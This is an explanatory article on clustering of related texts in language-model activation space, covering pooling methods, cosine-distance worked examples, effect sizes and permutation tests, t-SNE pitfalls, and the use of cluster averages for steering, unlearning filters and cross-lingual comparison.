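# Concept attractors in language models: why related texts form tight clusters in activation space, and what a cluster can prove

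## What does it mean for texts to cluster inside a language model?

As a large language model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers, which researchers can copy and compare. When several texts deal with the same thing, their lists often lie close together, even if the texts share few words. Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, call the region where the lists for one concept gather a "concept attractor". Some later work treats a tight cluster as the mark of one particular document. For instance, Vasilenko (2026), in *Identity as Attractor*, looked for such a cluster around a single file that defines an AI agent's identity. How much a cluster can prove depends on what the researcher measured and what they compared the cluster with.

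### From text to hidden states

Before a model can process a text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Common English words are often one token each, while words in many other languages are split into more pieces. Vasilenko's identity file, which is mostly in Russian, has 609 words and 1,631 tokens.

The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The list has 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, the model used for the main results of both studies above. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) lists 12 layers for GPT-2 Small, 22 for TinyLlama and 28 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

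Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text. The second, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites what was there before; each adds its output to the existing vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

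where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the vector once attention has made its addition. (The formula leaves out some rescaling between the steps.) Applying it layer after layer shows that the vector at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Its value for one token after one layer is a hidden state, also called an activation. Vasilenko's file therefore produces 1,631 hidden states at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, or about 6.7 million numbers per layer.

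Attention in these models runs only backwards, so a token's hidden state can depend on the tokens before it but not on those after it. As *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) points out, training pushes the last layer's hidden state towards the vector of the actual next token. This objective doesn't directly require sentences with the same meaning to have similar vectors, so when they do, the similarity is a by-product.

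### One vector for a whole text

Two texts rarely have the same number of tokens, so a researcher who wants to compare them first has to reduce each one to a single vector. There are two common ways to do it. Mean pooling averages the hidden states of all $T$ tokens at a layer:

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

Last-token reading keeps only the final hidden state, $h_T$, and discards the others.

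Attention in these models runs only backward, so only the last token can draw on the whole text. The survey *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025) gives this as the reason that reading a text's vector from its last token is the most common method for such models. But that one position has to hold information about the whole text. *Causal2Vec* (2025) cites findings that the final vector depends heavily on the last few words, which can skew the result for a long text.

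*Hierarchical Token Prepending* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2025) expresses this worry mathematically by limiting how far the vector of an $n$-token text can move when an early token $i$ changes slightly. Under last-token reading the limit is $K \cdot A_{n,i}$, where $A_{n,i}$ is the share of influence that reaches the final position from token $i$ and $K$ is a constant that depends on the number of layers. Under mean pooling the limit is $\frac{K}{n}\sum_j A_{j,i}$, which counts the influence of token $i$ on every position. If little of an early token's influence reaches the final position, last-token reading captures very little of it. Because these are only upper limits, they make the advantage of averaging plausible but don't prove it. The paper's experiments are more persuasive. On ArguAna, which tests whether a system can find the right document for a query, Mistral 7B scored 45.66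 out of 100 with mean pooling and 10.66 with last-token reading.

Mean pooling did not give the best results in every experiment. *M3DR* (2025), a project on document search across languages, built two versions of a retrieval model from Gemma 3. The version that read the last token scored 49.31, and the version that used mean pooling scored 35.85. Training for retrieval probably explains much of the last token's advantage here, because it can teach a model to put a summary in its final token. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) used hidden states to detect environmental, social and governance topics in financial sentences. The last token gave the best result on environmental sentences, and max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each coordinate, gave the best results on the other two topics. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle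 (of the Generated Tokens)* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2026) found that averaging helps for tokens the model has generated. For prompt tokens, averaging did about as well as the best single tokens near the end.

So there is no generally correct choice, and the choice can determine whether a cluster exists. Vasilenko compared the identity file and seven paraphrases of it with seven files about other agents. With mean pooling at layer 8, the average distance among the eight versions was 0.0106, and the average distance from them to the other files was 0.0260. With last-token reading, the distances were nearly equal, at 0.234 and 0.238. Vasilenko attributes this to the final hidden state mostly encoding what is likely to come next at that point in the file. That seems right, and it means that whether texts cluster always depends on the texts, the model, the layer and the way of reading.

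### Four sentences, worked by hand

The distances in the last paragraph are cosine distances. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine, so a distance of 0 means the vectors point the same way.

Suppose that a very small model gives each text a vector of only two numbers, and take four sentences with invented vectors:

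- Tea 1, "Steep the tea for three minutes": (4, 3)
- Tea 2, "Leave the tea leaves in hot water for three minutes": (3, 4)
- Bicycle 1, "Patch the tube before you pump up the tyre": (4, −3)
- Bicycle 2, "Mend the inner tube, then inflate it": (3, −4)

The cosine of two vectors is the sum of their coordinate-by-coordinate products, divided by the product of their lengths. Every vector here has length 5, since 4² + 3² = 5². For the two tea sentences, the sum is 4×3 + 3×4 = 24, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 and the distance is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. Length doesn't affect the result, so replacing (4, 3) with (8, 6) would give the same cosine. The same calculation works for the other pairs.

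| | Tea 1 | Tea 2 | Bicycle 1 | Bicycle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Tea 2 | 0.04 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| Bicycle 1 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Bicycle 2 | 1.00 | 1.28 | 0.04 | 0 |

The centroid of a group is the average of its vectors, which is (3.5, 3.5) for tea and (3.5, −3.5) for bicycles. Each sentence is at a distance of 0.01 from its own group's centroid. The within-group distance is the average distance over all pairs inside a group. Each group has only one pair, so this is just the distance between its two sentences, which is 0.04 in both groups. The between-group distance is the average over all pairs with one member from each group, which is (0.72 + 1.00 + 1.00 + 1.28)/4 = 1.00.

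Distances measured in real models are usually much smaller. Even Vasilenko's between-group distance, 0.0260, is below the distance between the two tea sentences. This is because hidden states at a given layer tend to share a large common component. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reports that two random sentences in GPT-2 have an average cosine of 0.996. A distance of 0.01 therefore can't be called small or large without another distance to compare it with.

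### Tight, separate, distinctive

A group is tight when its within-group distance is small, like the tea group's 0.04. Separation is the between-group distance minus the within-group distance, here 1.00 − 0.04 = 0.96. Pandey and colleagues use the same subtraction, with straight-line distance instead of cosine distance, and call the result a convergence index.

A group can be tight without being separate from other groups. Suppose the model had given the bicycle sentences the vectors (8, 6) and (6, 8). The tea group would be as tight as before, but the four between-group distances would be 0, 0.04, 0.04 and 0, averaging 0.02. The tea sentences would then be closer, on average, to the bicycle sentences than to each other, and we could learn nothing about tea from their tightness.

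Distinctiveness is a stronger requirement. A cluster is distinctive if it belongs to one text or concept alone, so that comparable texts neither fall inside it nor produce the same pattern. If we add a fifth sentence, "Let the coffee stand for four minutes", to the original vectors at (5, 5), its cosine with either tea sentence is 35/(5 × 7.07) = 0.99, a distance of 0.01. The tea group is still tight and still far from the bicycles, but the coffee sentence lies in the middle of it. The region may correspond to hot drinks, or to any instruction that mentions minutes. The bicycle sentences couldn't reveal this because they were too different from the tea sentences.

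The other half of the definition fails too. The bicycle pair has the same within-group distance as the tea pair and the same distance to the other group. Perhaps any two paraphrases would have these distances. If so, the pattern reflects what paraphrases have in common and isn't evidence that tea is special.

### Effect sizes and shuffled labels

Cohen's d is one of two statistics that studies of clusters usually report for the gap between within-group and between-group distance. It measures effect size by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the values inside the groups. In the tea and bicycle example, d is 0.96/0.198, or about 4.8, while a common rule of thumb counts 0.8 as large.

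The effect size d is the gap between two average distances divided by a measure of spread, so it depends on which spread is used. Vasilenko reports a d of about 1.9 at all three layers tested in Llama 3.1 8B, but the usual formula, applied to the averages and spreads in the same paper, gives between 4.1 and 4.4. The lower figure fits a calculation that divides by the spread of all 84 distances lumped together. That spread grows with the gap, so d could never pass about 2.1 however clean the separation. Vasilenko also cut the files to their first 512 tokens, got a d of 3.09 at layer 8 and concluded that the shorter files gave a stronger effect. But 3.09 is above that ceiling, so it must come from a different formula. The usual formula gives about 4.4 for the full files, so cutting them probably weakened the effect.

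A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. The researcher shuffles the group labels many times and recomputes the gap after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a gap matching or exceeding the real one. Four sentences can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so even the perfect grouping above has a p-value of 1/3.

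The same limit applies to larger experiments. Fifteen files can be split into a group of eight and a group of seven in 6,435 ways, so a test that shuffles whole files cannot give a p-value below about 0.00016. Vasilenko reports one below 0.0001, and a separate t-test in the paper gives p-values as low as about 10⁻³⁶ because it treats the 84 distances as independent, although each file is used in many of them. The gap is hardly in doubt, since at layers 8 and 24 every pair of versions of the identity file was closer than every pair that mixed a version with another agent's file. But d and the p-value measure only separation from the chosen comparison files, so d could be huge and the p-value tiny even if a sentence about coffee fell in the middle of the cluster.

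### Why a picture of clusters is weak evidence

People can't picture 4,096 dimensions, so papers often show their clusters with t-SNE, a method designed to place points on a flat plane while keeping near neighbours close together. Chytas and Singh open with a t-SNE plot in which 28 prompts, seven each about *The Lord of the Rings*, Narnia, *Star Wars* and Harry Potter, form clear clusters.

t-SNE turns the squared distances from each point to the others into probabilities of being neighbours, then arranges the flat points so that their probabilities match. The conversion has an odd property: adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels. Imagine two groups with a distance of 1 inside each group and 5 between them. The squares are 1 and 25. Add 600 to both and the distances become about 24.5 and 25, so the groups have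 all but merged. t-SNE can draw exactly the same picture for both cases.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved this property as a theorem in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. For any clustered dataset, there is an "impostor" dataset with arbitrarily weak separation and exactly the same possible t-SNE plots. They also took 200 equally distant points, changed the distances by no more than about one per cent, and got very different plots. Earlier proofs show that t-SNE draws clusters when the data has strongly separated ones, so we would expect Chytas and Singh's plot if their clusters are real, but the plot doesn't prove that they are. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) also notes that the relative positions and sizes of clusters in a t-SNE plot need not match those in the original space.

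The remedy is to calculate every distance on the full vectors and use the plot only as an illustration. Pandey and colleagues explicitly do this, so none of their reported numbers depends on a projection.

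## What did the concept-attractor study find?

In a paper posted on 30 December 2025, Chytas and Singh report that the layer at which prompts about one concept gather varies with the kind of concept. They also found that adding or subtracting the average hidden state of a group of prompts during generation can change what a model writes, and that this average can help a filter recognise questions the model should refuse. They explain the gathering by treating the layers as an iterated function system, a set of maps that pull points towards a fixed region, but the measurements don't depend on that explanation.

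### Which prompts gathered, and at which layer

In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the 28 prompts about four fictional worlds cluster at layer 24. Programming-language prompts cluster at layer 19, natural-language prompts at layer 27 and literature prompts at layer 18.

The best layers for fictional worlds and literature are six apart, even though the subjects seem closely related. The two sets of prompts may differ in some way that matters more than subject, or the data may not determine the best layer very precisely. Chytas and Singh also plotted Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Groups appeared in all of them, but at layers that varied with the model, so a layer number found in one model can't be assumed to apply to another.

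It is unclear which token the researchers read. Their formulas refer to the hidden state of prompt $k$ at layer $l$, but don't specify whether that is the last token, an average or something else. The choice can matter, because Vasilenko's identity file clustered under mean pooling but barely did under last-token reading. By contrast, *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) specifies the state at the final token of the prompt, before the model had written any of its answer.

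### How they chose the layer

Suppose there are $N$ concepts with $M$ prompts each. For the fictional worlds, $N$ is 4 and $M$ is 7. Chytas and Singh go through the same steps at every layer:

1. Average the hidden states of the $M$ prompts about one concept. This average, $a_i$, is their estimate of the concept's attractor.
2. Compute the inter-distance, the average distance between the attractors of different concepts. Four worlds give six pairs.
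3. Compute the intra-distance, the average distance from each prompt to the attractor of its own concept. Here that means 28 distances.
4. Subtract the intra-distance from the inter-distance, and keep the layer where the difference is largest.

In symbols, with $h_{i,j}$ for the hidden state of prompt $j$ about concept $i$ and $D$ for the distance,

$$a_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j} h_{i,j}, \qquad \text{Separation} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<k} D(a_i, a_k) \;-\; \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i,j} D(a_i, h_{i,j})$$

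This corrects two slips in the published formula, which counts the pairs of attractors with $M$, the number of prompts per concept, and gives $D$ as cosine similarity. With similarity, the rule would favour the layer where different concepts look most alike, so the study presumably used cosine distance.

For the tea and bicycle sentences, this rule gives a separation of 1.00 − 0.01 = 0.99, compared with 0.96 from averaging over pairs of sentences. The difference is small here, but it can be large when the groups are arbitrary. For example, suppose 28 vectors are all at right angles to one another, so that no prompt resembles any other, and are sorted at random into four groups of seven. Averaged over pairs, the within-group and between-group distances are both 1, so the separation is correctly 0. Under Chytas and Singh's rule, however, each vector makes up one seventh of its own group's average,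 which pulls that average towards it. The cosine between a vector and its group's average is $1/\sqrt{7}$, or 0.38, so the distance is 0.62. The averages of different groups are still at a distance of 1, so the rule gives a separation of 0.38 for groups whose members have nothing in common.

The bias can go the other way. If every vector also has a shared component as long as its private one, the same random grouping scores −0.12. So a score of zero has no fixed meaning, and a layer could score best partly because of how much all of its hidden states have in common. Leaving each prompt out of its own group's average before comparing its distances to that average and to the other groups' averages would remove nearly all of the bias.

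The way the layer was chosen also exaggerates the separation between clusters. Chytas and Singh pick the layer with the largest separation and then show the clusters at that layer, using the same prompts for both. If the scores of 32 layers were independent noise, the highest would on average be about two standard deviations above the mean. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the real bias is smaller, but it isn't zero. One could choose the layer on half of the prompts and measure the separation on the other half, or run a shuffled-label test that repeats the choice of layer after every shuffle. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* takes a similar precaution by computing similarity on different questions from those used to test the model's behaviour.

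Chytas and Singh offer one check on the choice of layer. For questions about invented authors, the separation peaks at the same layer whether they use the smallest, middle or largest of three sets of authors. This is some evidence that the peak is not noise, but it is weaker than three independent confirmations because all three sets come from a single dataset that GPT-4 wrote from a single template.

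### Clusters inside clusters

Chytas and Singh found that a concept's cluster can contain smaller clusters for narrower concepts. In their clearest case, they gave the model examples of a simple arithmetic operation, such as subtracting 2, and found separate groups according to how many digits the numbers had.

They then tested which average vector was best at making the model carry out the operation. The prompt contained only a number and an arrow, and they added each average to the hidden state. The table gives the percentage of numbers for which the model applied the right operation.

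| Vector added | −1, two digits | −1, three digits | −2, two digits | −2, three digits | +2, two digits | +2, three digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all examples | 96 | 58 | 66 | 19 | 93 | 51 |
| Average of two-digit examples | 97 | 61 | 81 | 27 | 95 | 56 |
| Average of three-digit examples | 98 | 84 | 68 | 43 | 93 | 67 |

The narrower averages did at least as well as the general one in every column, even when they came from numbers of the wrong length. For subtracting 2 from a three-digit number, the general average worked 19 per cent of the time and the three-digit average 43 per cent. Chytas and Singh suggest that the average of several clusters can land at a point that belongs to none of them. That seems plausible, and it makes "the attractor for subtraction" less definite, because the region one finds depends on how finely one divides the concept before averaging.

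The study also reports attractors as specific as a single text. The researchers took samples from BoolQ, a set of short passages with yes-or-no questions, and attached ten differently worded instructions to each one. At layer 16, the ten versions of each sample formed a cluster. All ten contain the same passage, which is probably much longer than the instruction, and texts that share most of their words are likely to have similar hidden states. The cluster is therefore weaker evidence of a common meaning than a cluster of prompts with different wording.

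### The words inside an average vector

The last step of a language model turns a hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A researcher can apply that step to any vector of the right size, including an average, and see which words score highest. Chytas and Singh list the top-scoring words for each fictional world.

The words for Narnia include "Tolkien", the author of *The Lord of the Rings*, and "British", which also appears for Harry Potter. Neither is a mistake by the model. Tolkien was a friend of C. S. Lewis, who wrote the Narnia books, and the two are often mentioned together. Narnia and Harry Potter are both British children's fantasy. The average vector for Narnia therefore contains associations shared with the other worlds as well as ones particular to Narnia, and the list of words doesn't show the proportions.

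The study covers only four worlds, which makes this hard to pursue further. Narnia prompts are separate from *Star Wars* prompts, but that is an easy comparison, and we don't know where a prompt about Philip Pullman's *His Dark Materials* or Lewis's own life would fall. "Tolkien" and "British" suggest that Narnia's region may have neighbours outside the four worlds.

### Steering doesn't need a distinctive cluster

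Whether such shared associations matter depends on how the vector is used. In steering, a researcher changes the output by adding a vector to the hidden states during generation or subtracting one from them. Chytas and Singh describe this as a pull of strength $\lambda$ towards a target $y$, so that a state $x$ moves by an extra $\lambda(y - x)$. In practice, they found that adding or subtracting a single average at one layer was usually enough.

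Chytas and Singh ran their main test on ParaDetox, a dataset of more than 10,000 toxic English sentences with neutral paraphrases. They averaged the hidden states of toxic sentences at layer 16 and subtracted that average from every token's state as Llama 2 7B rewrote the test sentences. They compared this with ICV, a method introduced in *In-context Vectors* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024). ICV takes the last-token states of a few toxic sentences and their neutral versions, finds the main direction in which the toxic and neutral versions differ, and adds that direction at every layer. ICV needs matched pairs (five in the ParaDetox test), while Chytas and Singh's method needs only the toxic sentences.

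| Method | Toxicity (lower is better) | Rouge (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B without steering | 71.60 | 73.15 |
| Examples in the prompt | 66.81 | 74.19 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 49.94 | 57.32 |
| ICV | 39.54 | 65.97 |
| Subtracting the toxicity attractor | 37.66 | 61.27 |

The original sentences score 84.58 for toxicity. The study uses Rouge, which measures how many words an output shares with a reference text, to check that the rewriting kept the content.

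The attractor method matches ICV on toxicity, but the table doesn't show that it is better. ICV was tested on 670 sentences, and the original sentences have the same toxicity score in both papers, so Chytas and Singh probably used the same test set. If so, the 1.88-point gap is about 13 sentences, roughly one standard error of either figure. The attractor method's Rouge score is also 4.7 points lower than ICV's. But it does about as well as ICV without any paired data, which is useful.

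None of this requires toxic sentences to have a region of their own. The average of the toxic sentences contains whatever makes them toxic and everything else they have in common, such as being short, informal and written online. In one rewritten example, the sentence lost its swear word, but it also gained a capital letter, and "cali" became "California". The model may make some of these changes whenever it rewrites a text, but they are also what we would expect if the vector had removed informality along with the toxicity. This is harmless or even welcome for someone who wants politer text, and it doesn't matter to them if informal but friendly sentences lie in the same region.

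The study also didn't test subtracting the average of ordinary, non-toxic sentences, so the table can't show how much the toxicity in the vector matters. Hidden states at one layer share a large component, so much of the toxicity average is probably the same as the average of any other text. If subtracting a neutral average also made the output less toxic, part of the effect would come from disturbing the model in a general way.

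Chytas and Singh used a similar method to switch between programming languages. They took 100 solutions to LeetCode problems, each in Python, Java, C++ and JavaScript, and averaged the hidden states for each language at layer 19. They then gave the model code in one language, with no instruction to translate it, and shifted its hidden states towards the average for another. They report success for every pair of the four languages, and better scores than ICV and several other steering methods. Another language model, o4, scored the quality of the code. Running the translated programs against test cases, which is possible for LeetCode problems, would be more convincing.

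This use still requires the average for Java to differ from the average for Python in a direction that leads the model to write Java. But anything the four averages share does no harm, because it is present before and after the switch.

Chytas and Singh also steer with attractors for single texts. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B to write new training examples from 100 real ones, shifting each prompt's attractor slightly to get variety, and trained small models on the results. Qwen2.5 0.5B reached 69.28 per cent accuracy on BoolQ with this data, against 64.16 per cent with data made by the usual method of raising the temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random. When they asked for facts about 35 famous people, the o4 judge marked a share as true that was about 20 percentage points higher than with a raised temperature. This method needs the region around an attractor to contain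 sensible variations on a text, but other texts may lie there too.

### Blocking does need one

Blocking is different because it depends on which texts fall inside the region. If the coffee sentence lies in the middle of the tea cluster, a filter that refuses everything near the tea centroid will also refuse questions about coffee.

Chytas and Singh tested blocking on *TOFU*, a benchmark by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024). Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 fictional authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They trained models on all 4,000 pairs, so the models knew about these authors only from this data. The task is to make a model behave as if it had never seen some of the authors while still answering questions about the others. The largest forget set, forget10, covers 20 authors and 400 questions.

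The attractor method averages the hidden states of the questions about an author and cuts off questions that land close to that average. On forget10 it had a Rouge score of 19.54, where a lower score means that the model's output contained less of the correct answers. Its model utility score, which covers everything the model is supposed to remember, was 61.34. The strongest baseline, ECO, scored 6.94 and 62.35. ECO comes from *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). It trains a separate classifier to spot questions about the forgotten authors and scrambles those prompts before they reach the model's layers. ECO did much better on Rouge and slightly better on utility, but it needs a trained classifier and the attractor method doesn't.

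A low Rouge score isn't quite the same as successful forgetting. Maini and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B scored 36.4 before it was trained on the authors and 98.5 afterward. It probably scored as high as 36.4 because the reference answers repeat much of the question. Asked which genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in, a model that knows nothing about her can restate the question, guess "romance" and get most of the words right. Both methods scored well below 36.4, but ECO's designers weren't aiming for the lowest score, because they wanted to imitate a model that had never seen the data.

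The score of 19.54 still gives a rough idea of how many questions got past the attractor filter. If refusals share no words with the reference answers and unblocked questions get almost perfect answers, about one question in five got through. Refusals probably share a few words with the reference answers, so the true fraction may be lower.

*ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) describes a filter that checks queries against forbidden material in up to two steps. Pan and Wang group the material into clusters with a separate embedding model, store the centroids, and let through any query that is far from all of them. If a query is close to a centroid, a language model reads a written description of each nearby cluster and judges whether the query belongs there. Pan and Wang added this second check because harmless queries can happen to lie near a centroid. With both checks, the filter refused more than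 93 per cent of questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and about 3 per cent of general-knowledge questions. These figures don't measure how many harmless questions the distance check alone would have stopped.

### Do two authors ever share a region?

A filter can block one author without blocking another only if the two have separate regions, and Chytas and Singh argue that the invented authors do. Their evidence is the plots of the clusters and distances, the separation score at each layer, and the small loss of utility.

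The separation score can't establish this because it is an average. Twenty authors make 190 pairs, so if two authors had exactly the same attractor, the inter-distance would fall by about half a per cent, too little to notice on a curve. The score describes a single pair directly only in the smallest version of the task, which has two authors. It also compares the forgotten authors only with one another, while wrongful blocking involves a forgotten author and a remembered one. In forget10, there are 3,600 such pairs.

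Utility covers the remembered authors, and it is the better evidence of whether they share a region with a forgotten author. If many of them did, the filter would have refused a large share of the questions about them and utility would have dropped sharply. Utility was only 1.01 points lower than with ECO, whose classifier had no false positives on this benchmark and so did not reduce utility.

However, utility can understate damage to what the model remembers about the invented authors. It is the harmonic mean of nine measurements, three each for remembered invented authors, real authors and general facts. If the nine were about equal and only the three for the invented authors fell, a 1.6 per cent fall in utility would mean a fall of about 5 per cent in those three. The test also covers only 400 of the 3,600 questions that forget10 leaves for the remembered authors, according to *Distribution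 Preference Optimization* (2025). *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) points out that TOFU doesn't test knowledge closely tied to what the model should forget, which is where overlapping regions would do the most harm.

There is also a simpler explanation for the separate regions. The prompt that Maini and colleagues gave GPT-4 asked for the author's full name in every question. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, used this to build a filter that only searches for the names of the forgotten authors. On forget10 it blocked 92 per cent of the questions it should have blocked, without harming the answers about other authors. They concluded that nearly every question names exactly one author, which makes the sorting trivial.

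The 20 questions about one author may cluster because they contain the same name. Training could strengthen this effect, since the model had to tell 200 names apart to answer correctly. The regions would then be real and separate, but they would be regions for names. A question that identifies an author without using the name would help test this. TOFU includes a question about the themes that Hina Ameen explores in the book *Shale Stories*. If the model had clustered what it knows about Ameen, the same question should still land in Ameen's region when the name is removed and only the book's title is left as a clue.

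## How widely does the pattern hold across languages, models and kinds of text?

Chytas and Singh drew most of their conclusions from one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Other researchers have found related texts close together in models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, using translations, arithmetic, scientific abstracts and short prompts about animals. The clustering is therefore easy to reproduce, but the texts sometimes cluster by meaning and sometimes by language, grammar or layout. The studies also differ on how deep in the model the clusters appear. All of them used open-weight models, because outsiders can't read the hidden states of closed ones.

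### Translations come together in the middle layers

The idea that related inputs share a region is about a year older than the term "concept attractor". Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, proposed that models place inputs with the same meaning near one another in their intermediate layers, whether the inputs are English, Chinese, code or images. They took the name from a neuroscience theory that one brain region combines information from vision, hearing and other sources.

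The main test used 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations and four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. At every layer, it measured the cosine similarity between the last token's hidden state in each sentence and in its translation. Hidden states at the same layer tend to be similar even when the sentences are unrelated, so the test subtracted the average similarity of sentences that weren't translations of each other. Translation pairs were still more similar, and the difference was largest in the middle layers. This held in Llama 2 and Llama 3, whose training data is mostly English, in Baichuan 2, whose dominant language is Chinese, and in BLOOM, which has no dominant language.

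They also compared sums in numerals with sums in words. "5+3" was close to "five plus three", which isn't surprising, since a model's vectors for "5" and "five" start out close. Expressions with the same value, such as "5+3" and "two plus six", were also closer to each other than expressions with different values. But the second number was always a single digit, so sums with the same value, such as 45+3 and 46+2, also start with nearly the same number, and their hidden states could be similar even if the model didn't do the addition.

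Wu and colleagues also used the logit lens, which scores words from a hidden state, as Chytas and Singh did with their averages. When Llama 3 read Chinese text, the English word for what came next scored higher than the Chinese word from about layer 17 to layer 31. However, *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) reports that a hidden state can be closest to one language's cluster and still decode into another language. The logit-lens result is therefore weak evidence of where the clusters are.

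Later work confirmed the middle-layer result in a much larger model. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, gave DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, sentences from novels in English and six other languages, with 1,000 to 3,000 pairs per language. Their measure, Information Imbalance, compares neighbourhoods instead of positions. For each English sentence, they found the English sentence nearest to it, then checked how near the translations of those two sentences were to each other, compared with all the other translations. In symbols, for $N$ sentences,

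$$\Delta(X \to Y) = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r^{Y}_{i,\,j^*(i)}$$

where $j^*(i)$ is the nearest neighbour of sentence $i$ in language $X$ and $r^Y$ is that neighbour's distance rank in language $Y$. A value near 0 means that neighbours in one language are also neighbours in the other, and 1 is what chance would give.

The value was lowest in the central layers for all six languages, although the effect was weaker for Hungarian. When the researchers shuffled the pairs so that sentences no longer matched their translations, the value was 1 at every layer. Averaging over many tokens gave a clearer signal than reading the last token.

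The same study suggests why the middle layers matter. An image model that predicts a picture piece by piece, much as a language model predicts text, represented pictures of the same kind of object most similarly 42 per cent of the way through its layers. DINOv2, an image model with a different training objective, did so at its last layer. A model that must predict the next small piece of its input probably has to shift from general content back to surface detail in its later layers.

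Other studies of translations agree. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports that similarity peaks in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B. *LinguaMap* (2026) compared English exam questions with versions in Spanish, French, Japanese, Arabic and Hindi, and found that similarity rose in the early layers, stayed high in the middle and fell at the end. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2025) found similar spaces in separate models trained on different languages, again mostly in the middle layers.

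### Translations still carry their language

In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that all layers are organised mainly by language rather than content. They took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, averaged the hidden states of each sentence in Llama 3.2 1B, and computed a centroid for each language. At the first, eighth and sixteenth (last) layers, 98 or 99 per cent of sentences were nearest the centroid of their own language.

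Martins and Dunn's test shows that language is recoverable at every layer, but not that language outweighs content. Suppose each hidden state is the sum of a language part of length 1 and a content part of length 3, and the parts for different languages and contents are all at right angles. A sentence and its translation share the content part, so their cosine is 9/10 = 0.9. Two unrelated sentences in the same language share only the language part, so their cosine is 1/10 = 0.1. Content dominates here, but averaging many sentences in one language cancels their content parts and leaves the language part. Each sentence then has a cosine of 0.32 with its own language's centroid and 0 with the others, so every sentence is nearest its own, as they found.

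Wu and colleagues' test doesn't settle this either. They compared a translation with an unrelated sentence in the other language, not one in the same language, so both findings can be true.

Neighbourhood measures such as Information Imbalance would give a perfect score even if the French sentences had exactly the same arrangement as the English ones in a completely different part of the space. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, call having the same arrangement "similarity" and having shared coordinates "alignment". They trained small models on artificial languages that shared the upper levels of their grammar but not the lower levels. Similarity peaked in the middle layers, as it does in real models. However, a simple classifier trained to read the shared content in one language worked poorly on the other unless the training data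 included sentences that mixed the two. More data without mixed sentences didn't help.

An attractor is a location in activation space, so a concept has one attractor across languages only if the languages' representations are aligned. Wu and colleagues' cosine similarities are direct evidence about this alignment, but most of the neighbourhood evidence is not.

### Scientific fields and flat boundaries

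Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics in Low-Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, tested much broader categories. They ran scientific abstracts from six fields through 11 models. For each of the 15 pairs of fields, they checked whether a flat boundary could separate every abstract in one field from every abstract in the other. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a flat boundary is the equivalent of a straight line on a page.

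Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B separated all 15 pairs of subjects perfectly. Mistral 7B failed only to separate computer science from electrical engineering. The two smallest GPT-2 models separated no pair perfectly, but the smallest still put 96.7 per cent of abstracts on the correct side on average. Accuracy increased towards the final layers in every family except Gemma, where it went up and down from layer to layer.

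Much of the difference between models follows the length of their hidden states. The number of separable pairs was 0 for models with 768 or 1,024 numbers per state, 5 at 1,280, 8 at 1,600, 13 at 2,304, and 14 or 15 from 3,072 upwards. GPT-J (2021) did as well as Mistral 7B (2023), and both have 4,096 numbers per state. Saglam and colleagues note that a larger space makes separation easier, so they dropped fields with fewer than 4,000 abstracts and capped the others at 20,000. A flat boundary can usually split randomly labelled points perfectly if there are fewer than twice as many points as dimensions. For Mistral Small, that limit is about 10,000 points, so two fields of 20,000 abstracts are far above it, but two fields of 4,000 would be below it.

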